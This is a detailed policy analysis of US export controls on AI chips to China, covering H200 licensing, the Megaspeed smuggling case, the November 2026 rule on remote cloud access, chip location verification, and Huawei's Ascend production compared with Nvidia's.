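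The effect on American companies depends on whether Nvidia sells H200s it already has or makes new ones. In December 2025 it had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources, and Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million. Selling from stock deprives American companies only of the chance to buy an older chip. Filling the remaining orders would have required at least 1.3 million new chips, and Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more.

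New H200s compete for production capacity with the chips American companies want most. TSMC makes both the H200 and Blackwell on its 4-nanometre production lines, and both use the same type of high-bandwidth memory. If those lines are full, every wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) used for H200s leaves one fewer for Blackwells. H200s were scarce because Nvidia had already moved production to Blackwell and the next generation, Rubin. Nvidia nonetheless insisted that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers.

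CFR's McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia makes in 2026. By that estimate, 1.3 million would be about 4%, a small loss to American buyers.

Chips were still scarce in November, when Kress said Nvidia's backlog of orders for its newest chips was so large that even the new rule on chips rented to Chinese companies abroad wouldn't reduce its revenue. Beijing's import block prevented most H200 sales to China. Neither country is now benefiting from the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which have about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the five largest American labs had at the end of 2025.

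Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers stronger protection through a right of first refusal. Chipmakers would have had to fill all outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and they couldn't have offered foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Microsoft, a major buyer of AI chips, supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported, and so did the White House. Negotiators left it out of the final defence bill that December.

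*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objected that the bill would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules and that posed no security threat. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that it would speed up China's own AI effort and stop American chipmakers from getting fair market prices. Higher prices for Nvidia's chips, however, would also raise costs for the American companies that buy them.

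BIS put a weaker version of the same idea into its January rule. The exporter vouches for American supply, BIS decides what to check, and the administration can change the conditions at any time. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), the June draft of what became the AI Overwatch Act, would have required officials to certify to Congress, before approving any licence, that it wouldn't reduce the supply of chips, or of components such as high-bandwidth memory, for American buyers. Congress would then have had 30 days to block the sale. The draft would also have cancelled every existing licence for China.

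A version of the bill is now close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed approved adding it to this year's defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure is intended to block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. At a hearing the same day, Huang agreed that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

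### The dispute over selling

Supporters of H200 sales argue that refusing to sell hands the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia says that blocking all exports helped only foreign competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed both the GAIN AI Act and Mast's bill. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that he endorsed a social media post arguing that Mast's bill would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill by 42 votes to 2.

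Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, supports selling by citing a precedent from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The piece argues that the same thing is happening in chips, as Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

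The Huawei figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Washington had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for sale by May, but Beijing kept them out. Huawei's sales grew while Nvidia, its strongest American competitor, had permission to sell, so American controls can't fully explain that growth. Selling chips to keep China dependent on them also works only if Beijing lets them in.

The revenue at stake is also small for now. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the autumn quarter is less than 2% of the revenue Nvidia expects in the following quarter. Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* reports that the company forecasts $130 billion for that quarter without any data-centre chip sales to China. Sales to China would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

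The main argument against selling is how much computing power China would gain. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally and each put its chips in one place, each would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

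BIS approved less than a third of that number. McGuire's central estimate is that Huawei will make one million AI chips in 2026, all weaker than an H200, so even the approved chips would have added roughly as much rated computing power as Huawei's output for the whole year, or more.

Kumar and Sahu think the concession is marginal because each approved company could buy at most 75,000 H200s, while Meta alone had more than 1.3 million GPUs at the end of 2025. They are right that these sales wouldn't have closed the gap in total computing power. But a Chinese lab doesn't need as many chips as Meta to train a better model than it has now, and 75,000 H200s would be a big addition for most Chinese labs.

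Much of the disagreement depends on how soon far more powerful AI will arrive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that policy should depend on whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, or levels off. If superintelligence is achievable, they want the tightest controls the government can enforce, because chips delivered in the next two or three years would matter far more than market share in the 2030s. If progress is slow, today's chips will be obsolete long before the competition ends, and it matters more who supplies the Chinese market in the meantime.

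Brookings accepted this reasoning and favored selling the chips, because in February 2026 it thought that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall". Models have improved rapidly since then, so the premise no longer holds. By Brookings' reasoning, this strengthens the case for keeping the chips out of China, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close.

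## Rented and smuggled chips: Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

While Washington and Beijing argued over the H200, Chinese companies were using stronger chips in other countries. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The B200 is from the Blackwell generation, which Trump had refused to let Nvidia sell to China. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the deal gave Tencent the rated computing power of about 34,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reported that ByteDance was expanding in Malaysia.

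### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

American export rules govern shipments. When a Chinese company rents computing power, the chips stay in Malaysia or Japan. The company sends its data and programs over a network and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships its customer no "commodity, software, or technology" and so falls outside the rules.

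The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China, which stopped a Chinese company from buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS didn't specify whether a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer had bought them "for" that customer, and many companies assumed that such purchases didn't count. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

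Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the true figure probably near the low end. The top of that range is hard to believe, since it would be more than 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts rented capacity at about one million H100e, more than a third of its estimate for China's total, although its more recent model puts the rented share at only about a fifth.

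### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, is the main example of how rental and suspected smuggling can overlap. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The rental business appeared to be legal under the rules as BIS enforced them then.

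The smuggling allegation arose because Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing chips, most of them Blackwells, have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. If the catalogued chips were a similar mix, they were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s, so Megaspeed probably had more compute to rent out than it is suspected of smuggling.

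Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation of the company but has not charged it. The missing chips could be in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The case also raises questions about enforcement. The American investigation began in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until November 23, 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American technology and seldom get one. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked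 to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

By then the case had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on November 12 over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the day of the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department's delay, and Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation.

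BIS listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that one is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. CFR's McGuire argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out a provision covering foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that shipping advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already gives the agency authority over advanced AI chips worldwide and any gap would therefore concern weaker chips.

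### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by counting smuggled chips as they left legitimate supply chains and as they reached buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two counts should roughly match.

Epoch AI's supply-side estimate starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which total about 280,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of this comes from two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment accusing employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion (with a range of 10% to 80%), and got a median of about 530,000 H100e.

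At the buyers' end, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year. It then added an allowance for chips that never pass through dealers, and arrived at a median of about 700,000 H100e.

Combining the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the top of the range is right, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

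Uncertainty about the detection rate contributes most to the width of the range. Epoch AI had no direct measurement of that rate and relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are somewhat lower, but they are not independent. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

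Customs records provide a separate check on the estimated total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, depending on whether the servers held H100s or Blackwells. That would be a large share of the total to come through a single route. But two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods in transit.

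In public purchasing records, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller quantities. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A few dozen chips add almost nothing to China's compute, but they matter because the controls were originally meant to keep such chips from the military.

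In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the amount of diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). If the publicly alleged cases are true, they alone contradict this, because they equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

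### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 334 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have a total TPP of 540 million, 45 times the limit.

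An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity between sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a single pool. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting above the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027. BIS will review applications case by case.

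BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media, if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but it could rent a large cluster to train a language model only if the data centre had a licence.

BIS also now argues that its 2023 rule on sending chips "for an entity" in China always covered supplying a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It says companies that broke the rule on this reading "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Suppliers could therefore face penalties for business that many of them thought was legal. Shortly before the new rule came out, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies,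 according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a further restriction, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. This exception doesn't lift the 12-million-TPP limit, so Microsoft can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent more than 758 H100s there to a Chinese lab. The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, which have to wait for licences before they can expand.

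The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. Unlike that rule's national ceilings, the new limits mainly target Chinese customers, so a Swiss data centre with no such customers still does not need a licence.

The rule restricts only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States. A Chinese lab that loses its cluster in Malaysia could therefore look for one in the United States, where it would compete with American companies for capacity. Here, light domestic rules weaken the export controls. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to check who rents from them. This would add paperwork for American cloud companies but would not limit how many chips they buy.

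The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests the agency thought it needed the extra authority. Congress hasn't passed the bill. Nvidia now supports legislation to give the November rule a firm legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

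### Early effects

Within a week of the rule taking effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* relays a report that Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Southeast Asian data centres now have more computing capacity than they can rent out. Because demand for Nvidia's newest chips exceeds supply, servers that no longer go to the region can go to other buyers, the largest of which are American.

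Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. The person estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. This is the clearest sign so far that offshore rental matters for frontier models, but it comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off. BIS may still grant licences, and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the 12-million-TPP limit also applies.

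Moonshot is also more exposed than most Chinese labs. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the rule to hurt mainly the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

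The delay at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is weaker evidence. The company missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, but the rule took effect only on November 19. Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on American labs' measures against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Z.AI had then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but one source thought the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

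### Enforcement and location checks

BIS relies on data centres to identify their customers and on exporters to collect that information. If a data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, so exporters have a strong reason to ask. But BIS has few staff to check whether the answers are true. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS also hasn't explained how it will judge applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies and gets no answer before the February deadline.

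Foreign governments could help. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, and the Commerce Department has threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Sellers could use site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a signalling method in which a trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres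 per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. SIA (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

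Nvidia has since adopted a limited version itself. On November 30 it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips they have and where, and that it would inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the AI chips Nvidia made in 2024 and 2025.

The Chip Security Act is close to passing. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and negotiators have agreed to keep it in the final text alongside the AI Overwatch Act, according to Eastland. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill. In November the White House had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

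Location checks would make smuggling easier to detect, but they wouldn't reveal who is renting a chip. A GPU in Malaysia rented by a Chinese lab would pass. The checks also wouldn't let the government switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

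## Huawei's Ascend chips: China's domestic substitute

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. American restrictions on the company began in 2019, three years before the first chip controls, when BIS put it on the Entity List. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS later barred foreign factories from making Huawei's chips, which crippled production of the original Ascend 910. Two years later Huawei was selling a successor, the 910B, made on the mainland by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

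Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei could sell more than that. In September its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, ruled out a full expansion into foreign markets because the company can't meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

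### What limits production

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a wafer. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Export rules bar ASML from selling them to China, and China's own machines reach only the 28-nanometre generation, as heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains. SMIC therefore prints fine layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost exactly with the one before, so SMIC gets fewer wafers out of its equipment and more faulty chips per wafer.

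Huawei's chips also have a lower transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this ratio to last until 2030.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Heffernan cites a September 2026 CNAS estimate of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, against 90% at TSMC. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI die.

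This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip is rated about a third slower than the one before it. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, roughly 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies from each wafer.

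McGuire suggests another reason, that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910C's dies. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI traces about $500 million of TSMC wafers to Huawei through another company, Sophgo. With that supply gone, the 950 depends much more on SMIC. SMIC's 7nm capacity is also small, and 15 Chinese designers are competing for it (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

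High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Ascend production more than processors do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified it as the bottleneck as early as September 2025. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in volume.

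Huawei responded by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory and is designed for processing the user's input. The 950DT uses the scarce fast memory and is designed for generating the answer, the stage at which the H20's fast memory also helped. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production depends heavily on where the memory comes from. The last column converts Epoch AI's chip counts using the chips' rated speeds.

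| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

On these figures, more than 40% of the computing power Huawei ships in 2026 relies on foreign memory and only about 14% on Chinese HBM. The smuggling entries are the weakest, because Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

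### How far behind Nvidia

The four rows add up to about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of that total, or up to 6% within the estimate's range.

Epoch AI also projects that the share could be around 1% through 2028. That figure counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM, while the 4% counts every kind of memory in the table, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline. On the narrower count, Huawei's share is about 0.5% in 2026 and would roughly double by 2028.

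The projection assumes that CXMT expands its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, that Huawei gets 75% of it at first and 65% later, and that a smaller firm, XMC, adds a tenth as much. Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even when Epoch AI assumed an implausibly large smuggling operation, ten times Huawei's domestic supply, Huawei's share was about 11%.

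Leaving out slower memory matters more, because half of the chips Huawei will make this year use it. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that the company would keep using it. But Tom's Hardware lists an Ascend 960PR for 2027 with a quarter of its sister chip's memory speed, which looks like the same approach. If so, 1% is too low for Huawei's total output, though the extra chips would be poor at generating long answers.

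McGuire reached similar numbers in December 2025 by assuming a number of finished chips, without modelling the memory. In his median case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its computing power falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. His aggressive case doubles the number of chips, which puts Huawei at 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the two cases.

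Forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low before. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. McGuire had used the same figure as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Still, much of the 2025 output came from the stockpile, which Huawei can't use again.

The rest of the gap comes from differences between individual chips. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation, makes up much of the company's current production.

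| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | planned for late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 5,000 |
| Trillion operations per second, 4-bit | 2,000 | – | 13,500 |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Chip-to-chip links (GB per second) | 2,000 | 900 | 1,800 |

Huawei's Ascend 950DT calculates half as fast as a chip Nvidia introduced four years earlier, but it has slightly faster memory and much faster links between chips. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers. It also delivers about 3.4 times the performance per dollar at the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024.

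### Horinger and the cost of linking weaker chips

Since Huawei can't match Nvidia chip for chip, it connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they work almost like one machine, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72 chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) attributes Huawei's engineering advantage to the system as well as the chip, especially the system's optical networking. CloudMatrix delivers about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second), almost double Nvidia's rack of the time. It draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack, so it uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

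The same trade-off appears on a larger scale at Horinger, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated how much electricity the chips inside could use. It then used Huawei's sales to infer the number and type of chips, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports. The method gives 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which are running. This is roughly consistent with the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

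Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026) allow a direct comparison with the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX's AI business runs in Memphis, Tennessee.

| | Horinger (November 2026) | Colossus 2 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | 170 | 946 |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
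| Kilowatts per H100e | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, and each unit of that power costs about two and a half times as much and uses about two and a half times as much electricity. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 2.3 gigawatts, which China could probably supply, and about 1.55 million Ascends, roughly all that Huawei will make in 2026.

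Another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, is a larger Ascend site than Horinger; Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100e. Huawei is still building at Horinger, but the 141,000 H100e projected there for early 2028 would be under 8% of what Epoch AI expects at Colossus 2 a year earlier.

The software effort required is harder to quantify. In a CloudMatrix system, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. This isn't possible in Huawei's new 8,192-chip system, where 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod, and a further layer of switches joins eight pods. Data going from one end to the other passes through shared links that can clog, so programmers have to split the work so that the chips exchanging the most data sit close together. This is easier for some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece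 of text to only a few of their many specialised parts and mostly generate tiny messages that don't need high-bandwidth links.

Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are harder to work with than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. In a sign of progress, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

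### Did the controls create a competitor?

Critics who argue that the controls strengthened the rival Washington wanted to hold back can point to Huawei's growth. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That would make it the dominant supplier in China. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, mainly to run models. Jensen Huang has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Some provinces have cut energy bills by up to half for large data centres, and Heffernan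 cites research that these subsidies go to sites using Chinese chips.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, used 68% of its capacity in early 2023 and nearly 94% in the second quarter of 2026, when it had record revenue of $3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes this growth mostly to the controls, which left Chinese chip designers with no alternative. However, SMIC's co-chief executive said the surge came mostly from power-management chips and other parts that surround AI processors, so it is weak evidence of a boom in Ascend chips.

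The objection doesn't distinguish between rules that affect Huawei in opposite ways. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, but restrictions on lithography machines, foreign factories and memory limit how many chips it can make. While Huawei sells everything it produces, more customers can't increase its output much. IFP concludes that selling American chips to China would add to its total computing power rather than replace domestic production. That conclusion holds as long as the shortage lasts.

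The timing suggests that Huawei would have become a serious chip company even without US export controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the next year, and Huawei had the first Ascend 910 before BIS cut it off from foreign factories. Without controls, Huawei would probably have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory, since it went to great lengths to get both for the 910C. Its chips would be better than they are now, and China would also have far more Nvidia chips.

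The critics have a stronger case on software. Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can get it, so if its chips were freely available, fewer developers would use CANN and find faults for Huawei to fix. The controls may also have helped Chinese chip manufacturing. MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes that making chips at home "gained urgency" with the sanctions. CSIS examined the 7-nanometre SMIC chip in Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone and found that China's gap with the best foreign factories had shrunk despite American obstacles.

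Washington could instead have kept the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory while letting Nvidia sell freely. In theory, this would have deprived Huawei of both customers and supplies. IFP doubts it would have worked, because it thinks Beijing would reserve a market for Chinese chips whatever American policy was. Beijing's blocking of the H200 supports that view, but it came after three years of controls had convinced Beijing not to rely on American supply. It is unclear whether Beijing would have gone as far in 2022.

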